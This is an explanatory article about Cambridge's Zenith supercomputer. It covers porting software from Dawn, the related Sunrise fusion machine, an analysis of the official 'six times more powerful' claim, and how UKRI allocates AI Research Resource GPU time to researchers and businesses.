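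Users have to install the right version of PyTorch themselves, because Zenith has no central set of Python packages and each project installs its own. The University of Cambridge gives instructions for a version built for Zenith's AMD chip, and warns that PyTorch's own website sometimes lags behind AMD's latest software. The university's August guide had no PyTorch instructions, so the first users had less help.

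Programs with hand-written CUDA code take more work. Programmers have to convert that code, usually to HIP, an AMD language that closely resembles CUDA, and then compile it for the MI355X. Simulation programs in C++ or Fortran also need compiling with AMD's tools to use the GPUs. A converted program may run slowly at first if its programmers tuned it for an Nvidia chip's memory and circuits.

Because of the torchrun fault, jobs on more than one node need a different launcher. Users can choose srun, which is part of Slurm, or mpiexec, although the version of mpiexec that comes with Slurm doesn't work for this. Torchrun normally gives each copy of a program its number and the details it needs to contact the others. Many ready-made training scripts rely on torchrun for these settings, so users may have to add a few lines to get them from Slurm. This is a nuisance for an experienced programmer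 and could be a real obstacle for a small company without one.

### Was Dawn harder to use?

Dawn required more changes to PyTorch programs. Its users had to load an extra Intel package, send the model and data to an "xpu" device instead of a "cuda" one, and call an Intel function to optimise the model. The University of Cambridge described these changes as straightforward and a few lines long. They could take longer in a large project that relied on other people's code, since every library with "cuda" written into its code would need the same change.

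Support for other AI software on Dawn was uneven. Programs written with TensorFlow, Google's alternative to PyTorch, needed no changes. Julia, a programming language popular with scientists, did not work properly on Dawn's GPUs in March 2024. Software support for Intel's GPUs has since improved. PyTorch has directly supported the type used in Dawn since version 2.5, though this support is still labelled a prototype.

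Simulation programmers may find Zenith about as demanding as Dawn. The University of Cambridge advised them to rebuild their programs with Intel's compilers for Dawn, even if the programs already worked on another Cambridge cluster. For Zenith, they have to rebuild them with AMD's compilers.

All of this comes from official instructions, which tend to describe the cases that go well. No researcher seems to have published how long it took to move the same program to both machines. The instructions suggest that Zenith is easier for the typical PyTorch user, because code from the internet will usually run on it.

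People who adapted PyTorch programs for Dawn can mostly reverse their changes. The situation is less clear for people who rewrote CUDA programs in SYCL, the open programming language that Intel promotes. SYCL can work on GPUs from all the main manufacturers, but the university's Zenith guide covers only AMD's compilers and the standard GCC compilers, and does not mention SYCL.

### Why use one machine for both simulation and AI?

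The University of Cambridge designed Zenith to bring researchers who run simulations and researchers who use AI onto one machine. This suits its joint funding, since the AIRR is for AI and the NCR programme is for scientific computing in general. It also suits the science, since a growing number of projects need both simulations and AI.

In Computer Weekly's *Sunrise, a supercomputer for nuclear fusion research*, the UKAEA's Rob Akers said the authority "can't forego 64-bit precision" because accurate simulations supply the data for its AI. A detailed simulation of a fusion plant has to follow heat, radiation, magnetic forces and mechanical stress, which all affect one another, and like a weather simulation, it needs 64-bit numbers. Scientists can then train a neural network on the results to predict the simulation's output. This network, called a surrogate model, can run on a laptop in a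 tiny fraction of the time.

A team might simulate a thousand possible designs for a component and train a surrogate model on the results. It could use the surrogate to screen a million more designs in an afternoon, then run the full simulation on the best few to check the surrogate's predictions. Doing all of this on a single machine means the data can stay where it is. If the simulations produced 100 terabytes of data, moving it to a separate AI machine over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 22 hours, and the team might have to repeat the transfer every time it added more simulations.

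The MI355X is a reasonable choice for this mixture. AMD cut the 64-bit speed of the chip's matrix cores, but Nvidia had already moved further towards AI. According to AMD's figures in Tom's Hardware, the MI355X has about twice the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's B200, and 288 gigabytes of memory compared with the B200's 192.

A shared machine has disadvantages too. Teams that only train language models have no use for fast 64-bit arithmetic, teams that only run 64-bit simulations can't benefit from the 4-bit and 8-bit circuits, and both wait in the same queue. Many older simulation programs run only on CPUs and would leave almost all of a Zenith node idle, so they belong on the NCR programme's CPU machines in Edinburgh and London.

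### What is Sunrise?

Sunrise is a separate supercomputer for fusion research, with the same underlying design as Zenith. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero paid for it, the UKAEA owns it and the University of Cambridge operates it. The UKAEA planned to have it running in June 2026, according to its announcement, *£45 million for UK’s first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy*. That month's TOP500 ranking listed Sunrise at Culham, the UKAEA's site in Oxfordshire. Sunrise is the first part of the computing planned for the government's AI Growth Zone there, an area set aside for AI data centres.

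Unlike Cambridge, the authority has published the size of its machine, Sunrise. UKAEA's *SUNRISE* lists 672 MI355X GPUs, which makes 84 nodes of eight. The machine also has 192 servers, each with two 56-core Intel processors, for programs that need CPUs, and a fast WEKA storage system. The whole machine is rated at 1.4 megawatts. The GPUs alone would draw up to about 0.94 megawatts, or two-thirds of that.

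Fusion researchers will use Sunrise to study turbulence in plasma, the extremely hot gas in which fusion takes place, and to develop materials that can survive inside a reactor. They will also work on ways to produce tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that most planned fusion plants need as fuel. Akers wants to train specialised language models on documents the authority has collected over decades.

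The UKAEA advertises a speed of "up to 6.76 exaflops" for Sunrise, which Computer Weekly describes as 8-bit performance. The figure matches AMD's specifications only if it assumes "structured sparsity", a technique in which half the numbers in each small group are zero and the chip skips them. AMD lists 10.07 petaflops per chip at 8 bits with this technique, and multiplying by 672 chips gives 6.76 exaflops. Most neural networks don't have their zeros arranged in this way, and without sparsity the peak falls to 3.38 exaflops. At 16 bits it is 1.69 exaflops, and at the 64 bits that Akers needs for his simulations it is 0.053 exaflops.

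## Is it really six times more powerful?

Zenith is probably less than twice as powerful as Dawn when both are measured the same way. It scored 1.8 times as high on Linpack, the standard speed test, and it seems to have 576 GPUs, which would give it about 1.7 times Dawn's rated speed for AI. The ratio can reach six only if Zenith's figure uses lower-precision numbers than Dawn's and includes a hardware shortcut that most programs can't use, or if the comparison is between single servers instead of whole machines.

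### What was supposed to grow?

The UK government did not specify in its January press release which measure of power would increase sixfold, and it described what would grow in three different ways. The headline referred to the Cambridge supercomputer, the summary to the AIRR's capacity at Cambridge, and the opening paragraph to the power of "one of the UK's leading supercomputing centres".

Cambridge's computing centre also has older machines for general science. Slides by its director, Calleja (2025), give the speed of all the centre's machines together as 30 petaflops, presumably in 64-bit arithmetic. Raising that sixfold would have meant adding 150 petaflops, more than four times Zenith's Linpack score.

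By the June launch, the claim had become a comparison between two machines. According to National Technology News, the companies involved said Zenith's processors deliver six times the performance of its predecessor. They don't seem to have explained how they measured this either.

### The Linpack score

According to TOP500, Zenith's Linpack run solved 4,644,864 simultaneous equations with the same number of unknowns. The standard method takes about 67 million trillion operations, which is two-thirds of the cube of the number of equations. The score is the number of operations divided by the time taken. Zenith scored 34.77 petaflops, so the run must have taken about 32 minutes.

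Dawn scored 19.46 petaflops in the same ranking, which makes Zenith 1.8 times as fast. Even this ratio is this high largely because Dawn reached only 36 per cent of its theoretical peak, while Zenith reached 75 per cent. Dawn's peak, which TOP500 calculates from the chips' advertised clock speed, is higher than Zenith's, at 53.85 petaflops against 46.16. If Dawn had reached the same percentage as Zenith, it would have scored about 41 petaflops and beaten Zenith.

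Zenith has the lower peak because it has fewer GPUs than Dawn. Each has about 1.5 times the 64-bit speed of one of Dawn's, which isn't enough to make up for the smaller number.

Judging an AI machine on this test alone would be unfair. The UKAEA's Rob Akers told Computer Weekly's *Nuclear Fusion HPC*, a podcast about Sunrise, that this kind of figure is "not the best metric for an AI machine", because language models work well with 8-bit numbers. But Zenith is also for simulations, and AMD (2026) itself points out that climate, materials and fusion researchers still depend on 64-bit arithmetic. For them, Zenith is at most 1.8 times as powerful as Dawn, and may be no more powerful if their programs already ran efficiently on Dawn.

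### How many GPUs does Zenith have?

Any estimate of Zenith's AI speed depends on its number of GPUs, which Cambridge has not published. The TOP500 entry gives a total of 156,672 cores, and the ranking seems to count each of a GPU's compute units as a core. A Zenith node has two CPUs with 64 cores each and eight GPUs with 256 compute units each:

(2 × 64) + (8 × 256) = 2,176 cores per node

Dividing 156,672 by 2,176 gives exactly 72 nodes, or 576 GPUs.

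The listed peak supports this. A total of 576 GPUs at 78.6 teraflops each provide 45.3 petaflops. That leaves about 0.9 petaflops of the peak for the 144 CPUs, or 6 teraflops each, which is plausible for a 64-core processor.

The size of the test problem is also consistent with 576 GPUs. The problem is a table of 4,644,864 by 4,644,864 numbers, which takes up 173 terabytes at 8 bytes per number. Engineers usually choose a problem that almost fills the memory, because larger problems give better scores. This one would fill 97 per cent of the 178 terabytes of memory on 576 GPUs.

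But the test used 576 GPUs, and Zenith may have more. TOP500 also ranks Sunrise one place above Zenith, with the same number of cores, score and peak, but the UKAEA says Sunrise has 672 GPUs, or 84 nodes, which should appear in the ranking as 182,784 cores.

Separate tests on two machines would be unlikely to agree to four digits. The engineers may have tested one machine, or 72 nodes of it, and entered the result for both because the designs are the same. In that case, nobody outside the project can tell which machine they tested, and Zenith's true size could differ somewhat from 576.

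The two entries are almost certainly separate machines, because Sunrise belongs to the UKAEA and TOP500 lists it at Culham. However, Capacity's *AMD powers 41% of new Top500 systems* (2026) describes both as part of Zenith, and AMD's own announcement places both at the University of Cambridge. The confusion is understandable, since the university operates both, but adding them together would double Zenith's GPU count to 1,152.

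### Speed at AI precision

The UKAEA's rating of 6.76 exaflops for Sunrise is based on AMD's figure of 10.07 petaflops per GPU for 8-bit numbers with structured sparsity. On the same basis, Zenith's 576 GPUs would total 5.8 exaflops.

Sparsity doubles the rating without making the chip do any more arithmetic. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, says the MI355X uses "2:4" sparsity, which means two of every four numbers must be zero. Suppose four neighbouring parameters in a neural network are 0.8, 0.1, −0.6 and 0.05. A programmer can replace the two nearest zero, 0.1 and 0.05, with zeros. The chip then stores only 0.8 and −0.6, along with their positions, and skips the multiplications by zero. It finishes in half the time, so the manufacturer counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them.

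To use sparsity, a researcher has to remove half of a network's parameters in the right pattern and usually retrain the network to recover the lost accuracy. Few researchers do this. Without sparsity, Zenith's 8-bit peak is 2.9 exaflops.

Dawn's figures take a little more work. Intel gives the number of operations that each of the GPU's 128 cores can do per clock tick: 256 at 64 bits, 4,096 at 16 bits and 8,192 at 8 bits. Dawn's 64-bit peak in TOP500 implies a clock of about 1.6 billion ticks per second. One GPU can therefore do 128 × 4,096 × 1.6 billion operations per second at 16 bits, or 0.84 petaflops, and twice that at 8 bits. All 1,024 GPUs come to 0.86 exaflops at 16 bits and 1.72 at 8 bits. (Dawn's 8-bit figure is for whole numbers, but the MI355X has the same speed for 8-bit whole numbers as for 8-bit floating-point ones, so the comparison still works.)

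This table compares the machines on equal terms, without sparsity. It assumes that Zenith has 576 GPUs.

| Measure | Dawn | Zenith | Zenith as a multiple of Dawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack score, 64-bit | 19.46 petaflops | 34.77 petaflops | 1.8 |
| Peak speed, 64-bit | 53.85 petaflops | 46.16 petaflops | 0.9 |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 0.86 exaflops | 1.45 exaflops | 1.7 |
| Peak speed, 8-bit | 1.72 exaflops | 2.90 exaflops | 1.7 |
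| Total GPU memory | 141 terabytes | 178 terabytes | 1.3 |
| Total speed of reading GPU memory | 3.4 petabytes per second | 4.6 petabytes per second | 1.4 |

The memory speeds in the table come from Intel, which lists 3.28 terabytes per second for Dawn's chip, and AMD, which lists 8 for Zenith's. None of the increases in the table is close to sixfold.

### Which comparisons reach six?

The ratio grows if Zenith's speed is rated using fewer bits per number than Dawn's. Halving the bits doubles a chip's rated speed, and sparsity doubles it again.

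| Zenith's peak speed | Dawn's peak speed | Zenith as a multiple of Dawn |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 16-bit | 3.4 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 8-bit | 3.4 |
| 4-bit | 8-bit | 3.4 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 16-bit | 6.8 |
| 4-bit | 16-bit | 6.8 |
| 4-bit with sparsity | 8-bit | 6.8 |
| 4-bit with sparsity | 16-bit | 13.5 |

The "six times" figure probably comes from dividing Zenith's 8-bit speed with sparsity by Dawn's 16-bit speed, because those are the figures the two machines' backers had already chosen to advertise. Dell (2023) announced Dawn as the country's fastest AI supercomputer based on Cambridge's own analysis of theoretical 16-bit speed, while the UKAEA advertises Sunrise by its 8-bit speed with sparsity. Dividing one design's headline number by the other's would give a similar answer.

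The result for 576 GPUs is 6.8, which rounds to seven. With 512 GPUs, or 64 nodes, it would be almost exactly six. The government may have based its claim on a slightly smaller machine than the one Cambridge eventually tested, or it may have rounded down to be safe.

Comparing single nodes also gives a factor of six, without mixing precisions. A Zenith node has eight GPUs and a Dawn node has four, and each Zenith GPU is about three times as fast as one of Dawn's at 16 bits, so a Zenith node is about six times as fast as a Dawn node. Dell could reasonably say this about its servers, but it would be wrong as a description of capacity at Cambridge, because Dawn has 256 nodes and Zenith seems to have about 72.

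Neither match is strong evidence of how officials arrived at six. The new chip is almost exactly three times as fast as the old one at equal precision, and computer makers often double things, so it is easy to get six by coincidence.

Comparing the two machines at different precisions is sometimes fair. Intel advises that 8-bit whole numbers on Dawn's chips are useful for running a finished network but not for training one, so a researcher training a model on Dawn would normally use 16 bits. Zenith's MI355X chips also have 8-bit floating-point numbers, which work for some training. If those are accurate enough for her model, she could move from 16 bits on Dawn to 8 on Zenith and get up to 3.4 times the speed from the whole machine. Someone running a compressed language model could see the same gain by going from 8 bits to 4. A factor of 3.4 is a generous but defensible estimate of the improvement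 for AI. Reaching 6.8 takes either sparsity or a jump from 16 bits to 4, and few researchers could do that without losing accuracy.

### Could Zenith be much larger than the test suggests?

Zenith would need 2,048 GPUs to be six times as fast as Dawn at equal precision. That is about three and a half times as many as the TOP500 entry implies, so Zenith is very unlikely to have that many.

Sunrise cost £45 million for 672 GPUs, or about £67,000 per GPU. At that price, 2,048 GPUs would cost £137 million, nearly four times the £36 million for the Cambridge expansion. Sunrise's budget also covered 192 CPU servers and a storage system, so £67,000 is too high for the GPU nodes alone, but probably not by that much.

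Supplying 2,048 GPUs with electricity would also be a problem. At 1,400 watts each, they could draw 2.9 megawatts, and Cambridge planned to raise the capacity of its data centre's main hall to only 1.8 megawatts in April. Dawn uses 1 megawatt, according to Calleja's slides. The 576 GPUs in the TOP500 entry could draw 0.8 megawatts, so if the two machines share the hall, it would have just about enough power for both.

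Zenith may be less than six times as powerful as Dawn. If it has 672 GPUs, like Sunrise, it would be twice as fast as Dawn at the same precision, rather than 1.7 times as fast.

### Does "sixfold" include Dawn?

The January announcement described an increase in Cambridge's capacity, which most readers would assume still included Dawn. On that reading, Zenith only had to be five times as powerful as Dawn for the two together to have six times Dawn's power.

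Counting both machines together helps the government's case slightly. Their combined Linpack speed is 2.8 times Dawn's alone, and their combined 16-bit speed is 2.7 times. Comparing Zenith's 8-bit speed with sparsity to Dawn's 16-bit speed gives 7.8, which is further above six than before.

Counting Dawn is also questionable. By mid-November the UK government was offering AIRR users only Zenith at Cambridge, so for a new applicant Zenith replaces Dawn's capacity rather than adding to it.

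The AIRR also has to share Zenith with the National Compute Resource, and neither programme seems to have published how they divide the time. At equal precision, the AIRR would need about 59 per cent of Zenith to match the whole of Dawn. If its share were proportional to the £16 million of the £36 million that Varsity attributed to DSIT, it would get 44 per cent, equivalent to 256 GPUs. Those would have three-quarters of Dawn's rated speed at 16 bits, so the AIRR's capacity at Cambridge would fall once Dawn stopped. This is only an illustration, because the division of time may be unrelated to the division of costs.

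### Why rated speed differs from speed on real work

A chip's rated speed assumes that every circuit is busy on every tick of the clock, at the highest clock speed. This requires a constant supply of numbers. The MI355X can do 2,517 trillion operations per second at 16 bits but can read only 8 trillion bytes per second from memory, so to reach its rated speed it has to do about 315 operations with each byte it reads. Multiplying two large tables of numbers allows this, because each number is used in thousands of multiplications.

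A language model writing an answer for a single user uses little of the chip's arithmetic speed. The chip does only one multiplication and one addition with each two-byte parameter it reads. That is one operation per byte, so memory speed limits the chip to an average of about 8 teraflops, or 0.3 per cent of its rating. For this job Zenith is 1.4 times as fast as Dawn, which is the ratio of their memory speeds.

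Many simulations have the same problem. TOP500 publishes a second test for them, HPCG, in which the computer does only a little arithmetic with each number it reads. El Capitan, an American machine, scored 1,809 petaflops on Linpack but 17.4 on HPCG, or about 1 per cent as much. Japan's Fugaku is only a quarter as fast as El Capitan on Linpack, but its HPCG score was 3.6 per cent of its Linpack score and within a tenth of El Capitan's HPCG score. Cambridge doesn't seem to have published an HPCG score for either of its machines.

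Zenith's own Linpack result is the main public measurement of the MI355X at 64 bits. It works out at 60 teraflops per GPU, or 77 per cent of the chip's rating, which is good for a new machine. The chip can work well in large numbers. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that Lux, an American system built from the MI355X, entered the November ranking in 14th place.

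There is less evidence about AI. AMD's published training times compare the MI355X with Nvidia's chips, not Intel's. For Dawn's type of chip, Lockwood lists 263 teraflops at 16 bits, measured on a preproduction version of the Aurora supercomputer. It is unclear whether this figure is for a whole GPU or one of its two halves. A half seems more likely, because the same list gives 17 teraflops at 64 bits, while Dawn's GPUs averaged about 19 each on Linpack, which normally gives a lower result. If so, the chip reached 63 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed. If the figure is for a whole GPU, the chip reached only 31 per cent, and Zenith's real advantage could be greater than its rating suggests.

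A
better test would be HPL-MxP, a version of Linpack in which the computer does most of the calculation at low precision and then corrects the answer. LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the June ranking, was 3.6 times as fast on it as on ordinary Linpack. TOP500 called this gain modest and attributed it to the machine's lack of special circuits for low precision. Zenith has those circuits and should gain more, but neither it nor Dawn seems to have a published score, and nobody seems to have timed the same AI training job on both.

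For individual researchers, the speed of each GPU may matter more than the system's total speed. 10,000 GPU hours on Zenith are equivalent to about 30,000 on Dawn at the GPUs' rated 16-bit speeds, or 24,000 if the job depends on memory speed. But fewer GPU hours are available on Zenith, whose 576 GPUs could supply about 5 million a year running nonstop, compared with Dawn's 9 million.

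## Who can use it, and on what terms is it free?

In late 2026, researchers could apply for AIRR time on Zenith through two routes, Gateway and Rapid Access, which both offer enough computing for a short project. The AIRR's larger awards had all closed, and none had included Zenith. University researchers get their time free. Businesses also pay nothing for the computing, but subsidy rules require them to cover part of their project's total cost.

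### Which routes are open?

The table lists the main routes that the AIRR has offered since late 2025.

| Route | Who can apply | Size of award | Time to use it | Machine | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 GPU hours | 3 months | Isambard-AI or Zenith | Open, no closing date |
| Rapid Access | UK businesses, up to medium size | Up to 20,000 GPU hours | 3 months | Isambard-AI or Zenith | Open, no closing date |
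| Innovator | Same as Gateway | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU hours | 6 months | Isambard-AI or Dawn | Closed 16 January 2026 |
| AI for Science | UK researchers and businesses in priority fields such as fusion and medicine | 200,000 to 1 million GPU hours | 6 months | Isambard-AI or Dawn | Closed 21 December 2025 |
| AI Open Access | Same as AI for Science | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours | 6 or 12 months | Isambard-AI | Closed 17 July 2026 |
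| Cloud pilot | UK businesses, up to medium size | Up to £400,000 of credits | Not published | Commercial cloud services | Closed 24 July 2026 |
| Sovereign AI | UK start-ups of strategic importance | Up to 1 million GPU hours | Not published | Isambard-AI | Latest round closed |

Large companies can use Gateway too. UKRI requires the project leader to have a contract with an organisation, and the contract must last longer than the project. It also does not accept Gmail addresses, so an independent programmer would probably have to set up a company or join someone else's team. The UK government says all projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it.

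UKRI designed Gateway partly as a trial for people who would later apply for more computing time. In its guidance for the Innovator route, UKRI (2025) expected applicants to have already used a Gateway award. For those who had not, it treated the first month as a test and released the full award only if the project passed, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU hours. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* requires even fellows with AIRR time reserved for them to start with a Gateway award.

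Cambridge currently has no route for projects larger than Gateway. The AI Open Access call, which replaced the Innovator route for larger projects, offered only Isambard-AI. Users who finish a successful Gateway project on Zenith can start another, separate one. They can also ask for a single 50 per cent top-up, to a total of 15,000 hours, if they have used more than 90 per cent of their hours and still have time left on the project.

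Zenith's size probably explains this. The UK government's guidance, *AI open access call* (2026), gives the call a budget of up to 8 million GPU hours. Zenith could supply only about 5 million a year, compared with about 48 million for Isambard-AI. A single award of 1.4 million hours would use more than a quarter of Zenith's annual capacity.

The Sovereign AI route is for a small number of companies. Sovereign AI is a government fund that invests in British AI start-ups and offers them computing time. It selects companies for their importance to the UK, growth prospects, research quality and need for large-scale computing, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. In three months the fund received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours, more than Isambard-AI could supply in a year, according to its *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI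 Startups* (2026). The fund describes the AIRR as including Isambard and Dawn, but the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* mentions only Isambard-AI as the machine for these awards.

In the cloud pilot, the government tried paying for time on commercial machines instead. *Cloud access call* (2026) describes a plan to give about 20 projects up to £8 million in credits in total. Businesses had one week in July to apply. The government planned to hold a ballot if far too many applied, and engineers at the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory, were to help successful applicants with their software.

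### How do the AIRR and the NCR programme share Zenith?

No division of Zenith's time between the two programmes has been published, so the best clue is the user guide. In it, the University of Cambridge tells all prospective users to apply through DSIT or UKRI. Every project gets an allowance of GPU hours, and the guide describes only one queue for Zenith's GPUs. The two programmes may therefore not have their own fixed sets of GPUs, and UKRI could change the balance by awarding more hours through one of them.

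For NCR users, UKRI promised "a simplified system" that would suit people who had never used a supercomputer. It was not ready in early November 2026. In the meantime, environmental scientists apply through the process described in *Applying to use high performance computing services*, a guide from the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), which is part of UKRI. In an ordinary grant proposal, they state which NCR machine they want, how many hours they need and any work they have done to check that the machine suits their programs. If the proposal wins funding, NERC helps them find an appropriate machine, which may not be the one they named. This is much slower than Gateway for anyone who doesn't already have a grant proposal under way.

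Cambridge may also be able to allocate some of the time itself. When UKRI invited universities to host NCR machines in October 2025, it kept control of the access policy but expected to leave about 5 per cent of the time to the host. Five per cent of all the time on Zenith would be about 250,000 GPU hours a year, but Cambridge would get less if the allowance applies only to the NCR share.

The terms of that invitation may also explain why the two programmes ended up on one machine. Universities had four weeks to apply, and the hardware had to be delivered by the end of March 2026. UKRI suggested expanding existing systems to save time. Cambridge was already working on a new AI machine, so putting the NCR money into it would have been a quick way to meet the deadline.

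UKRI offered each host up to £9.5 million for hardware and up to £2 million a year from 2026 to 2031 for running costs. The maximum over five years is £19.5 million, the amount ITPro reported for Edinburgh and for UCL, so about half of UKRI's contribution at Cambridge was probably for running costs. If DSIT's reported £16 million all went on hardware, the AIRR paid for about 63 per cent of the equipment and provided 44 per cent of the total funding. With 63 per cent of Zenith, AIRR users would have the equivalent of about 360 GPUs, or slightly more 16-bit computing power than Dawn gave them. Some of DSIT's money probably went on running costs too, so a share based on hardware spending would be between 44 and 63 per cent. UKRI may have divided the time on some other basis.

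### How does UKRI choose Gateway projects?

The process has six steps:

1. The applicant fills in an online form and uploads two documents. One covers the organisation and its costs, and the other answers the assessment questions. Only the answers count towards the score.
2. A member of the UKRI and BIST team gives the application a "light touch" review, considering whether it uses AI in a new way, who would benefit from the results and how it supports government priorities.
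3. The team puts each application in one of three tiers.
4. Every two weeks, the team decides how many GPU hours it can give to new projects, based on existing awards and how busy the machines are.
5. The top tier gets hours first, and people who have never used the AIRR have priority. If there isn't enough for everyone in the tier, the team chooses partly at random.
6. If any hours are left, the team distributes them in the middle tier, again partly at random. The bottom tier gets nothing.

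Suppose the team has 100,000 GPU hours, enough for ten full awards, and 14 applications in the top tier, four of them from new users. It could give the new users the first four awards and draw lots among the other ten for the remaining six. Each experienced applicant would then have a 60 per cent chance, and the middle tier would get nothing. (UKRI does not explain exactly how it combines the priority for new users with the draw, so this is only one plausible method.)

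One person reading briefly can tell a strong application from a weak one, but probably can't reliably rank 14 good ones. The random draw is faster than a more detailed review, and it prevents a reviewer's preference for a famous university or a fashionable subject from deciding the close cases.

The disadvantage is that good projects can lose through bad luck, which makes it hard to plan research around an award. UKRI does not carry unsuccessful applications over to the next round. In the example above, an experienced applicant would have a 16 per cent chance of losing twice in a row. Applicants can also improve their odds by applying more often. UKRI sets no limit on Gateway applications from one researcher as long as each project stands alone, so a group with five ideas can enter the draw five times. For the AI Open Access call, described in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, each person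 could lead only one application.

Giving priority to new users stops experienced groups from taking most of the computing time. Those groups already have working programs and know how to write a successful application. But newcomers are more likely to waste computing time while they learn, and researchers in the middle of productive work may have to wait behind them. This would matter less if experienced users could move on to a larger award, which they currently can't do on Zenith.

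Rapid Access is simpler: the team checks only that the project is within the AIRR's scope, that access would add value and that there are no compliance concerns. UKRI doesn't mention tiers or a draw for this route. The team aims to review applications weekly and provide access within two weeks. A year earlier, UKRI (2025) was aiming for monthly reviews and access within two months. The faster process suits start-ups, but with so few checks, some public computing may go to work that a company would otherwise have paid for.

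### Why do applicants for large awards judge one another?

The largest AI Open Access award is worth 140 Gateway awards, so it needs closer scrutiny. Officials have tried several kinds of reviewer for large awards. According to *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), an independent panel of scientists and computing experts would judge the AI for Science call. UKRI planned to use two expert reviewers for each Innovator application. For AI Open Access, it chose distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another. Neither current Zenith route uses distributed peer review, but UKRI could well use it again if it offers larger awards at Cambridge.

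Each applicant has three or four weeks to review up to five other proposals, according to the official guide, *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026). They give each proposal one to five stars and are advised to write at least 250 words of comments, which UKRI passes on unedited. Reviewers who miss the deadline or consistently give poor scores without good reason have their own applications rejected. Reviewers may not use AI tools to write their reviews, because the proposals are confidential.

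This means UKRI doesn't have to recruit outside experts or organise a panel, since a call with 100 applicants also has 100 reviewers, who can provide up to 500 reviews. The government also hopes the method will make feedback faster, better and more consistent.

Applicants could mark down their rivals, so UKRI divides them into separate pools, each with its own budget. Suppose people in pool A review proposals from pool B. Someone in pool A who unfairly gives a pool B project one star gains nothing, because any hours that project loses go to other projects in pool B.

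Even with separate pools, a start-up has to describe its plans to several reviewers, some of whom may work for competitors. Reviewers must keep proposals confidential and declare conflicts of interest, but the start-up has no easy way to check that they do. Reviewers may also lack the relevant expertise. According to the guide, they may receive proposals from outside their own discipline, so a fusion physicist could be judging a drug discovery project.

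After the reviews, UKRI uses the same three tiers and partial randomisation as for Gateway, though it says that only highly competitive applications enter the draw. Luck can therefore play a part in awards of more than a million GPU hours. Successful applicants must also accept that officials may pause their access if an urgent national project needs the machine.

### What does "free" mean for a business?

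University researchers with an AIRR award still need money for staff and data, but UKRI does not ask them about those costs, as it does businesses. Free computing for a business counts as a subsidy because the government is giving one company something that its competitors have to buy. To comply with the Subsidy Control Act 2022, UKRI limits the share of a project's total eligible costs that the free computing can make up.

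| Type of project | Micro or small firm | Medium-sized firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study or industrial research | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Experimental development | 45% | 35% | 25% |

A feasibility study tests whether an idea could work, industrial research looks for new knowledge that could lead to products, and experimental development turns existing knowledge into something like a prototype. The limits are tighter for experimental development because it is closer to the market and so more likely to give a company an advantage over its competitors. Large firms can use Gateway but not Rapid Access.

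If a small firm receives computing worth £20,000 for a feasibility study, the computing can be at most 70 per cent of the project's total cost. The project must therefore cost at least £28,571 (£20,000 ÷ 0.7), and the firm has to cover the other £8,571. For experimental development the limit is 45 per cent, so the total must be at least £44,444 and the firm's part rises to £24,444. A large firm would have to cover £20,000 for a feasibility study and £60,000 for experimental development.

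These costs need not be extra, because UKRI particularly welcomes spending on software development and AI training for staff, and most companies with a serious AI project would be paying for some of that anyway. Three months' work by an engineer on £60,000 a year costs £15,000, which would cover the small firm's share of the feasibility study but not its share of the experimental development. The rule could be an obstacle for a start-up whose founders don't yet pay themselves.

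To work out how much of its own money it would need, a company also has to know what value UKRI puts on a GPU hour, which UKRI doesn't seem to publish. At £1 per hour, a full Rapid Access award would be worth £20,000. At £2 per hour, it would be worth £40,000, and a small firm would have to cover £17,143 for a feasibility study or £48,889 for experimental development. UKRI may give the price in the application templates, which are available only through its online portal.

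### What can a researcher do with 10,000 GPU hours?

A full Gateway award is enough to run about 4.6 GPUs continuously for three months, one eight-GPU Zenith node for 52 days, or all 576 GPUs for 17 hours. UKRI did not reduce the number of GPU hours when it replaced Dawn with Zenith's faster GPUs, so it roughly tripled the computing power of a Cambridge award.

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to correct it. If a Zenith GPU achieved 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak of 2.5 petaflops, which is reasonable for a well-tuned program, it would do a thousand trillion operations per second, or 3.6 million trillion per hour. The estimates below assume that speed.

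| Task | GPU hours on Zenith | Number of full Gateway awards |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt a 70-billion-parameter model using 100 million tokens | 12 | 0.001 |
| Train a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens | 1,600 | 0.16 |
| Train a 17-billion-parameter model on 340 billion tokens | 9,600 | 1 |
| Train a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 175,000 | 18 |
| Train a 405-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 10 million | 1,000 |

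The award is easily enough to adapt an existing model, even with dozens of failed attempts. It is also enough to train a modest model from scratch. The second and third rows are based on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model out of a limited amount of computing. Training the 17-billion-parameter model would leave almost none of the award for tests or mistakes, so a sensible researcher would choose a smaller one.

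Companies now train even small models on far more text than that rule suggests, because the extra text improves the models without making them more expensive to run. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on that much text would take the compute of 18 Gateway awards, which is more than the largest Innovator award provides. The model in the last row is roughly the size of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. Training a model that size would occupy the whole of Zenith for about two years.

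Users also have only three months to use their hours. They can ask for a start date up to a month after they apply, but they can't postpone the project once they have the award, and UKRI grants extensions only in exceptional circumstances. Any time they take to get a program working on AMD's chips therefore comes out of the three months. A company with a full Rapid Access award gets 20,000 GPU hours, enough to keep one Zenith node busy for 104 days, about two weeks longer than the company has. To use all the hours, it needs to run separate jobs on several nodes or split one job between nodes despite the torchrun fault.

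## What research has been done on the Cambridge machines?

Hundreds of projects have used Dawn, mainly in medicine, climate science and fusion, but few published results clearly depend on it. The best-documented project connected with Dawn is a satellite model that its developers trained on other chips. Most of the other projects are still in progress, or their teams have described their findings without numbers. Zenith is too new to have produced much research.

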